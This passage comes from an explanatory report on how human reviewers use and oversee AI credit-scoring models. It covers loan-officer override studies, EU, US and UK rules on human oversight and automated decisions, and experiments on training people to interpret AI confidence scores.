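The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

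The average gain is weak evidence of better judgement. Officers approved credit limits that were 27% larger on average, but profit rose by only 9%, so each yuan of credit earned less. The estimate also depends on the assumption that borrowers would have repaid equally well on the AI's terms. When the researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount wherever the AI's limit allowed it, the results became much weaker. But the AI also recommended higher interest rates, and some borrowers might have gone elsewhere to avoid them, which would make the officers' contribution larger than it appears.

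The differences between loans are more informative. The table converts the researchers' estimates into yuan per 100,000 yuan lent. Each figure is the difference between the officers' contribution to profit on loans with a given feature and on loans without it.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +370 |
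| Comment discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +220 |
| Comment mentioned support from family | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Colleague who took the application worked in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −700 |
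| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 26% | −230 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −380 |

The first five rows describe what researchers call soft information, which is hard to record in a data field. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had few debts and were willing to support the business. Another found that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The AI had data on the debts but not on the reason for them, so the explanation added information, as the car buyer's new contract did. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment likewise did better with a clinical history that the AI lacked.

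*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) describes how officers find such facts. They treat striking figures in an application as red flags that show where to ask questions. A reviewer who sees a sudden rise in debt could likewise call the applicant to ask about it.

Requests for documents that the AI had already processed were associated with worse results. Chen and colleagues interpret these requests as a sign that officers distrusted the algorithm, and one officer told them that long experience gave officers better judgement than the model. Double counting the information in those documents could also explain the result. The evidence for either explanation is weak because the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for all the other features.

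They also treat a borrower's loans from other lenders as a sign of distrust, but those loans don't show what the officer thought. A simpler explanation is that these files are complicated and the model handles them better, as it did in the car-loan experiment.

A list of the model's inputs might help officers tell which facts the model has already used. The journal editorial describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people tended to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not their own information was useful. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this tendency. For the reviewer of the car buyer's application, such a list would show whether the 12% already reflects the buyer's new job.

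Soft information may also become less reliable as applicants use AI to present themselves. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. When language models helped with 15–30% of the applications, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without an increase in defaults. When the share was 60–75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort and rejected more good borrowers.

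### Targets, bonuses and tired officers

The Chinese lender put a large screen in its meeting room that showed each officer's approvals in real time. Officers who had fallen behind the usual pace then contributed about 700 yuan less per 100,000 lent. They probably felt pressure to approve loans quickly, and better knowledge of the AI's recommendations would not have removed that pressure.

Until 1 July 2024 the company evaluated officers without an explicit measure of loan quality. From that date, the number of approvals and the default rate counted equally. After the change, officers' notes about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and the losses linked to shared home provinces and remote areas were no longer statistically significant.

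The losses linked to falling behind colleagues, to borrowers with other loans and to repeated document requests all grew. Busy hours and holidays made a significant difference only after the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who had more to lose from a bad loan relied less on the AI and found the work more tiring.

This differs from what Züger and colleagues heard in Germany, where experts expected staff to follow the system for fear of consequences. Both reactions are plausible, and which is more common may depend on the lender's rules. Following the model is safer for officers if the lender questions every override, but they may prefer to trust themselves if it judges them by defaults on their loans.

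The Chinese figures compare two halves of one year at a single lender, which also separated its loan-approval department from its sales department at around the same time, so the new evaluation policy may not be the only cause. The busiest hours are also only an indirect measure of tiredness. Officers approved the most loans between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when they may have been in a hurry rather than tired.

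### Staff who stop noticing errors

The Chinese officers often changed the AI's terms, but other staff may change them too little. Crosman found that bank leaders worry about inattentive staff, and industry observers share that worry. Their concern doesn't show how many mistakes staff miss or what those mistakes cost.

Theory gives good reason for the concern. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that the better an AI gets, the less people gain from checking it carefully. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of files and a reviewer catches half the errors, so 5% end up wrong. If the lender buys a better model that is wrong on only 6% and the reviewer stops checking, 6% end up wrong, which is more than before.

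Lu's summary describes an attempt to keep microloan evaluators engaged by presenting them as the main authority in the decision. The evaluators processed information more deeply and felt more responsible. Their decisions were no worse, but the summary doesn't report that they improved. In a related experiment, evaluators who had guidance on considering the applicant's perspective and circumstances became more accurate.

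Mina Martin's *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (2026) reports that research by MIT and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia favours "beneficial friction", which means slowing staff down at useful points so that they don't rely too much on AI. A lender could do this by asking reviewers to note their own view before they see the PD, much as the evaluators in Wang, Zhang and Lu's trial decided first. Because all the evaluators did so, the trial didn't test whether deciding first caused the improvement.

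### Referred files and confidence scores

These studies provide little direct evidence about confidence scores. The suppliers in the slider trial saw a score based on the probability of timely payment, but both groups saw the same score. The experiments by Lu and his colleagues varied the information and the reasons, and the Chinese small-business officers worked from recommended loan terms. None of these comparisons shows whether a reviewer would do better with "12%", with "above the cutoff" or with an uncertainty range. The webinar came closest to training, but it taught suppliers when to use the slider and didn't test whether they understood the score.

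The files also differed from those a bank refers to its reviewers, because the Chinese officers saw every application, including ones that the car buyer's bank would have approved or declined automatically. Her reviewer sees borderline applicants, and a new fact is more likely to change the decision for them than for an applicant with a PD of 1%, so the reviewer may have more chances to help. But a misjudged fact is also more likely to change a borderline decision, and the car-loan experiment suggests that people misjudge risky applications more often.

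Selective labels also limit the Chinese records. The company isn't allowed to keep information about rejected applicants, so nobody can check whether officers turned away people who would have repaid. Losses of principal were also very rare, partly because the company presses borrowers' relatives and business contacts for payment. The records therefore can't show whether officers are good at spotting people who will default. Judging a single reviewer's overrides is even harder because there are far fewer loans to compare.

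A trial at a commercial bank may help fill some of these gaps. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a plan to study 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, with half the officers using one of two versions of an AI assistant. The researchers planned to record the officer's and the AI's assessments of each application, along with the final decision. The officers were due to use the assistant until September 2026, and the trial is scheduled to end a year later, which leaves time to see how approved loans perform.

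## What the rules require of reviewers and lenders

None of the main rules on credit decisions in the EU, the US or the UK explicitly requires a lender to test whether its reviewers can interpret a PD. The closest is a provision of the EU's AI Act that requires the people who oversee a credit model to be competent and trained, but it won't apply until December 2027. The rules already in force are indirectly relevant, because they cover whether a person really made the decision or whether the lender gave the true reasons for it.

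### Which credit models count as high-risk

Among the AI systems it permits, the EU's 2024 AI Act regulates those intended for "high-risk" uses most strictly. These uses include evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies, and establishing their credit scores. The Act places some duties on the provider, who develops a system, and others on the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is usually both.

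A credit model on the high-risk list stays there even if a reviewer sees every file. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification only on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. A score may be a number, a ranking or a label, so a traffic-light rating could qualify. If several AI systems jointly influence a decision, the draft treats them as one system, which could include a tool that writes the loan memo.

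The same draft leaves out AI that assesses companies, even when the owner personally backs the loan. It also leaves out systems that only set prices, value collateral or monitor loans after the bank grants them. A reviewer in business lending may therefore work with the same kind of PD as the car buyer's reviewer, but under none of the high-risk rules.

The German interviewees disagreed about whether the recommendation system was "AI", and the answer also affects whether the Act applies to it. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the managers were right that the system applied only fixed if-then rules, the Act doesn't cover it.

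### What the AI Act expects reviewers to understand

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. For the car buyer's file, the instructions should make clear whether "confidence: 88%" is just 100% minus the PD. But Article 13 doesn't prescribe a measure of calibration, so a provider could report only an AUC.

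Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, deals with the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
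- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Automation bias is the only error of judgement on this list. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study mostly made the opposite mistake and gave a good model too little weight. Training that covered only automation bias could lead such reviewers to discount the model even further.

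Article 14 also places the duty on providers, who have little control over how a bank runs its credit department. A software vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a reviewer more than ten minutes per file or remove a sales target. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

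Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters for the German staff who feared the consequences of a single wrong decision, because a right to override the system is of little use if using it endangers a reviewer's career. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor the system by following existing rules on their internal governance, but this doesn't apply to the duty to assign competent reviewers.

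The AI Act doesn't require a second person to check a credit decision. The two-person rule in Article 14 applies only to certain systems that identify people biometrically, so the German banks' "four-eyes" principle doesn't come from the Act.

### Later dates and a weaker duty to teach

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26.

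Systems already in use before December 2027 fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. A bank could introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, never have to meet Article 26 for that model. This gives lenders a reason to put off redesigning old models, even though a model's calibration can deteriorate as the economy changes. It is less clear whether retraining a model on newer loans would count as a significant design change.

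The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, taking into account people's experience and the context in which they use the system. The new text adds that providers and deployers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" for any individual.

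The Omnibus explains that a strict AI literacy obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A lender could probably meet the amended duty with a sensible introductory course that never explained what a 12% probability of default means.

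### When accepting a score becomes an automated decision

Data-protection law already applies to reviewers' work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

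*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, tested how far this right extends. A person refused a loan asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa described its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while the banks made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the bank in this case almost always refused a loan when the score was low. A bank employee's formal approval at the end of the process therefore did not take the score outside Article 22.

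The judgment concerned a score that an outside agency passed to a bank. It did not directly decide what happens when a bank calculates a PD itself and a reviewer accepts it, but its reasoning makes a purely formal review risky. A legal commentary published by Mondaq concludes that human intervention must involve real reflection. Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, the person intervening should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

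A reviewer who accepts the recommendation in 97 of 100 referred files may have clicked "confirm" without reading them, or may have examined each one and found additional information in only three. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether a person made the decision. A record of what the reviewer checked and why the recommendation seemed right is better evidence. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a poor way to demonstrate independence, because needless overrides make decisions worse.

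The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them using automated processing, including a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. An employee who can't interpret the probability of default will struggle to provide either.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

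In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit the right to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the main factors behind the decision. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B covers files like the car buyer's, where a score falls in a grey band and a person then assesses the application and refuses it. The stated reasons must come from both the scoring system and the person's assessment. The reviewer or the lender's software therefore has to identify what raised the PD, and the reviewer has to keep that separate from any further concerns. A reviewer who ticks "insufficient income" out of habit, when recent missed payments caused the high PD, gives the applicant a false reason. Keeping the two separate also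 helps the reviewer avoid counting the model's evidence twice.

US bank regulators also issue guidance on managing the risks of models, but this guidance has become less demanding. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the framework in place since 2011. The Fed issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

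The new guidance contains no enforceable standards. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*. A bank whose reviewers misread its scores would therefore face objections only if the misreading contributed to such a practice or breach.

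The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. In the car buyer's file, the guidance would apply to the model that produced the PD but not to a chatbot-style tool that turned the PD into a persuasive memo. The agencies plan to ask for information about the excluded systems.

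### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a lender must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring.

The consequences of failing this test have changed. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK lender may now let software make most significant decisions, provided the lender informs applicants and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A lender whose reviewers merely confirm recommendations may be better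 off admitting that the process is automated and offering those safeguards.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It planned to keep the previous version available until it had finalised the update, which Hogan Lovells expected in summer 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A credit reviewer who sees a file only after the refusal letter has gone out would fail that test.

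The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Training staff and proving that it worked

A lender can meet a duty to train reviewers by holding a course, but if it had to show that the training worked, it would need evidence of what reviewers could do afterwards.

| Rule | Duty to train reviewers | Duty to show that training worked | In effect |
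|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | No | Since February 2025; weakened in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No, but providers must make output interpretable | No | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for those who oversee high-risk systems | Not expressly, but they must be competent | From December 2027 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Not expressly | No, but a lender that relies on human review must be able to show it was real | Yes |
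| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Not expressly | The same | Since February 2026 |
| US Regulation B | No | No, but the stated reasons must be accurate | Yes |
| US model-risk guidance | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | Since April 2026 |

Article 26 comes closest to a duty to show results because it lists competence separately from training. A reviewer who still reads a PD range of 2% to 25% as a 25% risk after completing a course has had training but lacks competence. Article 4 doesn't require anyone to guarantee an individual's literacy, but Article 26 still requires competence specifically from the people a lender chooses to oversee a high-risk system.

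The Act doesn't specify how a lender should demonstrate competence, and many firms seem unprepared to do so. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who has the authority to override a model, but a lender would need some kind of test to find out who can interpret the model's output.

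### Supervisors' doubts about human review

In 2026 some financial supervisors questioned how much protection human review provides. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered keeping overall accountability for AI more important than human review. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that relying on a person to check everything AI agents do was "unlikely to be realistic" and called for more sophisticated governance and accountability.

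The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar discussion among experts from banks and technology firms, who were not speaking for the regulators. They said firms widely rely on human review, though it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested testing systems in advance as an alternative, including with unexpected data.

Breeden's argument from speed was about software that trades or makes payments rapidly. It has little relevance to credit reviewers, who see only the referred files and have minutes for each. The more serious objection is that reviewers may have time to look and still miss the problem, as professionals did with the discriminatory AI in the European Commission's experiment.

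In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue for keeping people involved because they can correct errors and bias, be held responsible, and respond to an individual's circumstances with empathy. In credit, the argument for human review is strongest where individual circumstances matter. Testing before launch might miss an unusual case such as the German severance payment, but an analyst who talks to the applicant can catch it. The lender's own calibration checks are the better safeguard against bias affecting a whole group.

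Responsibility is a weaker argument when the reviewer has no real power over the outcome, because the lender then gains someone to blame for a decision the model effectively made. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports the aims they describe, in part because of how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. They also list three reasons overseers fail: relying too much on the system, having too little time, and knowing too little to challenge it. Training could help with overreliance and lack of knowledge, but only the lender can give reviewers more time.

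## Studies that tried to teach people to use AI confidence

Little of the research on this kind of training has involved credit reviewers. Most participants in the experiments have been online volunteers in a single session. They learned quickly when told after every case whether the AI had been right, but short tutorials had mixed results. Older research on teaching probability is more encouraging, though it did not involve AI.

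### Fifty judgements with immediate answers

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience what an AI's confidence score means. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, who watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. They did this 50 times, earning one cent for each correct judgement, and typically finished the experiment in about nine minutes.

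The animations had equal numbers of dots in each colour and gave no clue to the right answer, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four versions of the score, chosen at random.

| Version of the score | When to trust the AI | Correct in first ten trials | Correct in last ten trials |
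|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the score perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants with the overconfident version accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

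The reversed version was much harder, because high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of that group as non-learners, meaning that they were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% of participants in the other groups were non-learners.

Credit reviewers can also face a reversed scale if, after years of using credit scores, where a high number means a safe borrower, they move to a lender that shows a PD, where a high number means a risky one. Participants had to discover the reversal themselves, but a lender can tell its staff which way the scale runs.

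### Baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people turn the AI's stated confidence into their own belief that it is right:

log odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log odds of its stated confidence

Log odds, the logarithm of the odds, are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, which determines how far they believe an AI that reports 50% confidence. The number *w* is their sensitivity, or how much their belief changes with the AI's confidence. Someone who takes the score at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. Someone who ignores it has a *w* of 0, and someone who treats high confidence as a bad sign has a negative *w*.

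The researchers estimated that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and an average *w* of 0.69. A person with those values believes that an AI is right about 65% of the time when its confidence score is 50%, and about 89% of the time when its score is 90%.

After every trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the result was. Suppose someone in the overconfident group is 89% sure the AI is right, and it is wrong. The group's average learning rate for baseline trust after an AI error was 0.46, so *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.89, or about 0.4. By the end, the group's average *b* was −1.9 and its *w* was about 2.8. A person with those values thinks an AI reporting 60% confidence has only a 32% chance of being right, but still believes one reporting 90%.

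In the reversed group, the learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they had learned to read the scale in reverse. The non-learners ended close to zero, so they had stopped using the score but had not worked out that it was informative when read in reverse.

The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' individual judgements, so it describes the general pattern better than it predicts any one person's next decision. It still helps distinguish two kinds of misreading. A credit reviewer who thinks every PD is too low has a problem with baseline trust, while one who reacts the same way to a PD of 6% and a PD of 15% has a problem with sensitivity.

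### Why fifty loans would teach less

The scores in this experiment were unusually easy to learn from. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply that the overconfident AI was right about 1% of the time when it reported 60% confidence, 26% of the time at 70% and 95% of the time at 80%. Even the standard AI was right almost every time it reported 70%, so its score wasn't calibrated either. Participants only had to find the score at which the AI changed from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a cutoff from experience, but not that they can learn what a calibrated 70% means.

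Loan outcomes differ much less from one PD to the next. Suppose a bank's model gives a PD of 8% to borrowers whose true risk is 12%. Among 50 such borrowers, a reviewer should expect six defaults instead of four. But even if the 8% were correct, six or more would default about one time in five, so the reviewer could not tell from these loans whether the model was wrong. The results would also arrive late, and there would be none for declined applicants.

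Participants had no competing evidence either, because the dots gave no useful information. Credit reviewers, like Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, have their own opinions to weigh against the model's output. The session also ended after 50 trials, so nobody knows whether participants would have remembered the lesson a month later or applied it to a different AI.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, by Lu and Yin, reports three randomized experiments on how people judge a model when they get little feedback on its performance. They judged it partly by how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. A credit reviewer who did this would come to trust a model that shared the reviewer's mistakes and distrust one that could correct them. So even a reviewer with long experience of a model may not know when it is right.

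### Telling people about the model

An approach that takes less effort is to explain what the AI can do before people start using it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this could help people decide when to rely on AI, and that accuracy figures need explaining because an everyday user may not know what a benchmark score of 85% means. The paper proposes this education but does not report a trial of it.

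Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, ran a randomized experiment that varied whether people received a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the particular model. An interactive tutorial about the particular model helped people who were good at the task rely less on the AI when they could do better themselves. None of the tutorials changed how much weaker performers relied on it. This suggests that an introductory course on AI is a poor substitute for teaching credit reviewers about the model they use.

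Telling people an AI's overall accuracy may not help them much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. The participants solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answers. Everyone saw the accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but participants still didn't follow the AI often enough. In two further experiments with 20 people per group, adding the AI's probabilities to its answers did not significantly improve accuracy.

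More specific information looks more promising. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

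Participants who received any of this extra information did better overall than those who received none. The confidence score and the accuracy for similar individuals both helped people tell when to follow the AI, though the accuracy figure seemed to work slightly better. The researchers made the test hard by choosing cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with misleadingly high figures.

This is a better result than Zhang and colleagues got from showing confidence in a similar task. But the extra information about individual cases stayed on the screen throughout. Participants also completed ten practice cases and got feedback after every decision, including the 40 that counted towards their bonus. The experiment therefore tests what a better display adds to practice, and a reviewer who heard the same facts in a classroom might benefit less.

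### Tutorials built from a model's mistakes

Showing people an AI's mistakes can make them trust it too little. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave its answer and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of the ten each time. During the training, they looked for errors in the AI's answers and highlights on eight more reviews, then learned which errors they had missed.

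Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% among participants who had the training. When they started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also didn't get better at resisting wrong advice. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

The choice of training examples probably contributed. The AI was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others, so the training gave participants an exaggerated idea of how often it failed. They had already underestimated the AI before the training, when they guessed that it had been right on about six of the ten reviews when it had been right on eight. Accuracy fell most, from 68% to 63%, among participants who saw the AI's worst cases first.

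The evidence that the training did harm is inconclusive. A fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and changes in how people used the AI did not differ significantly among the four groups. The experiment took 51 minutes on average, so fatigue may explain some of the decline. A lender still has reason to be careful with a training session made up of the model's most memorable failures, particularly if its reviewers already give the model too little weight, as Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists did.

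Other tutorials try to correct people's view of their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that one such tutorial made no significant difference overall. It helped people who had overestimated their performance rely on the AI more appropriately, but people who had underestimated themselves did worse afterwards.

Chance could explain part of this pattern. People who do better than they think in one round have often been lucky and will tend to do worse in the next, with or without a tutorial. People who do worse than they think have often been unlucky and will tend to improve. Still, the result fits the idea that one warning can't suit everyone. Telling people they are less capable than they believe may help an overconfident reviewer but discourage one who already defers too much to the model.

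### Lessons about where a model fails

More ambitious training teaches people which cases an AI handles badly. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built a simulated AI that answered every question correctly on some topics and none correctly on others. Fifty people practised on nine questions chosen to represent these topics. After each question, they saw the correct answer and two related examples, then wrote down what they had learned. They could read their notes during a test of 15 more questions, each of which they either answered themselves or left to the AI.

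Only 25 of the 50 people wrote accurate lessons, such as that the AI was good at questions about music. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people". The trained group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, and an untrained group scored 57.6. The comparison put the trained group at a disadvantage, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

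Participants who had written accurate lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the trained group. The training may work for people who understand it, but people who work out the right rule may be better at answering questions anyway. On topics that the training had not covered, trained participants scored 70.9 and untrained ones 72.9. There were too few of these questions for a reliable comparison, but the scores don't suggest that the training carried over to new topics.

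In a later experiment, described in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people the rules instead of asking them to work them out. They used records of human and AI decisions to find kinds of cases on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each kind, such as clear roads at night. Participants judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and saw how well people and the AI did on similar cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

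The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, with the AI's answer and confidence score on the screen. Each group had about 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs per condition.

| What participants had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% |
| AI and general information about it | 77.2% |
| The same, plus a simpler form of practice with feedback | 80.4% |
| The same, plus lessons about where the AI fails | 82.6% |
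| Those lessons, plus advice during the test on when to use the AI | 79.9% |
| The advice during the test, without lessons | 81.4% |
| AI alone | 79.0% |

Everyone received the general information that the AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. People who had only this information did no better with the AI than without it. Those who also had the lessons improved by about five points, the only significant gain over the information-only group, and took about two seconds less per photograph.

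It is less clear that the lessons' content mattered, because simpler practice with feedback produced more than half of the gain. The two-point difference between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance. Adding advice during the test didn't help people who had taken the lessons.

The same method did not improve accuracy on a second task, in which people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. Participants were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. Even without lessons, they were slightly more accurate than the AI (72.9%) and far more accurate than people working alone (52.8%), so there may have been less for the lessons to correct.

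A credit version might teach reviewers that the model understates the risk of self-employed applicants, using real files as examples. To write that lesson, the lender would need enough finished loans to know where the model is wrong and whether reviewers do better there.

### Probability lessons and how long they last

Some of the best evidence for training comes from studies in which people learned to reason about probability without an AI. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, compared two computer tutorials on how to revise a probability given new evidence. One taught people to put percentages into a formula, and the other taught them to turn the percentages into counts of people, known as natural frequencies.

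The car buyer's file shows how the second method works. Of 100 applicants with her PD of 12%, 12 will default and 88 will repay. Suppose a signed contract for a better-paid job is half as common among people who default, so that 3 of the 12 have one, compared with 44 of the 88. Of the 47 people with such a contract, 3 will default, or about 6%. A reviewer would get the same answer by halving the buyer's odds of default, but the steps here are easier to follow.

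Both groups applied what they had learned to new problems equally well, but the people who learned to use frequencies improved more at first and kept more of that improvement on a test weeks later. The problems supplied all the necessary numbers, while a credit reviewer usually has to guess how much more common a fact is among people who repay than among people who don't. Training in frequencies can prevent calculation errors, but it can't improve that guess.

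Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that short lessons also helped volunteers who predicted world events in tournaments over four years. Those who had less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from base rates, had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters. Forecasting is probably closer to a reviewer's work than a textbook problem is, because the forecasters had to find their own evidence and put a probability on an uncertain event. But they had volunteered, so they may have been keener to learn than staff on a compulsory course.

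### Whether training has to be extensive

Dreyfuss and Hoong are more pessimistic about training and argue for simplified signals. They write that most research suggests training is ineffective unless it is very extensive, such as a statistics course, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. They add that when conditions change, a lender can change the display without retraining people.

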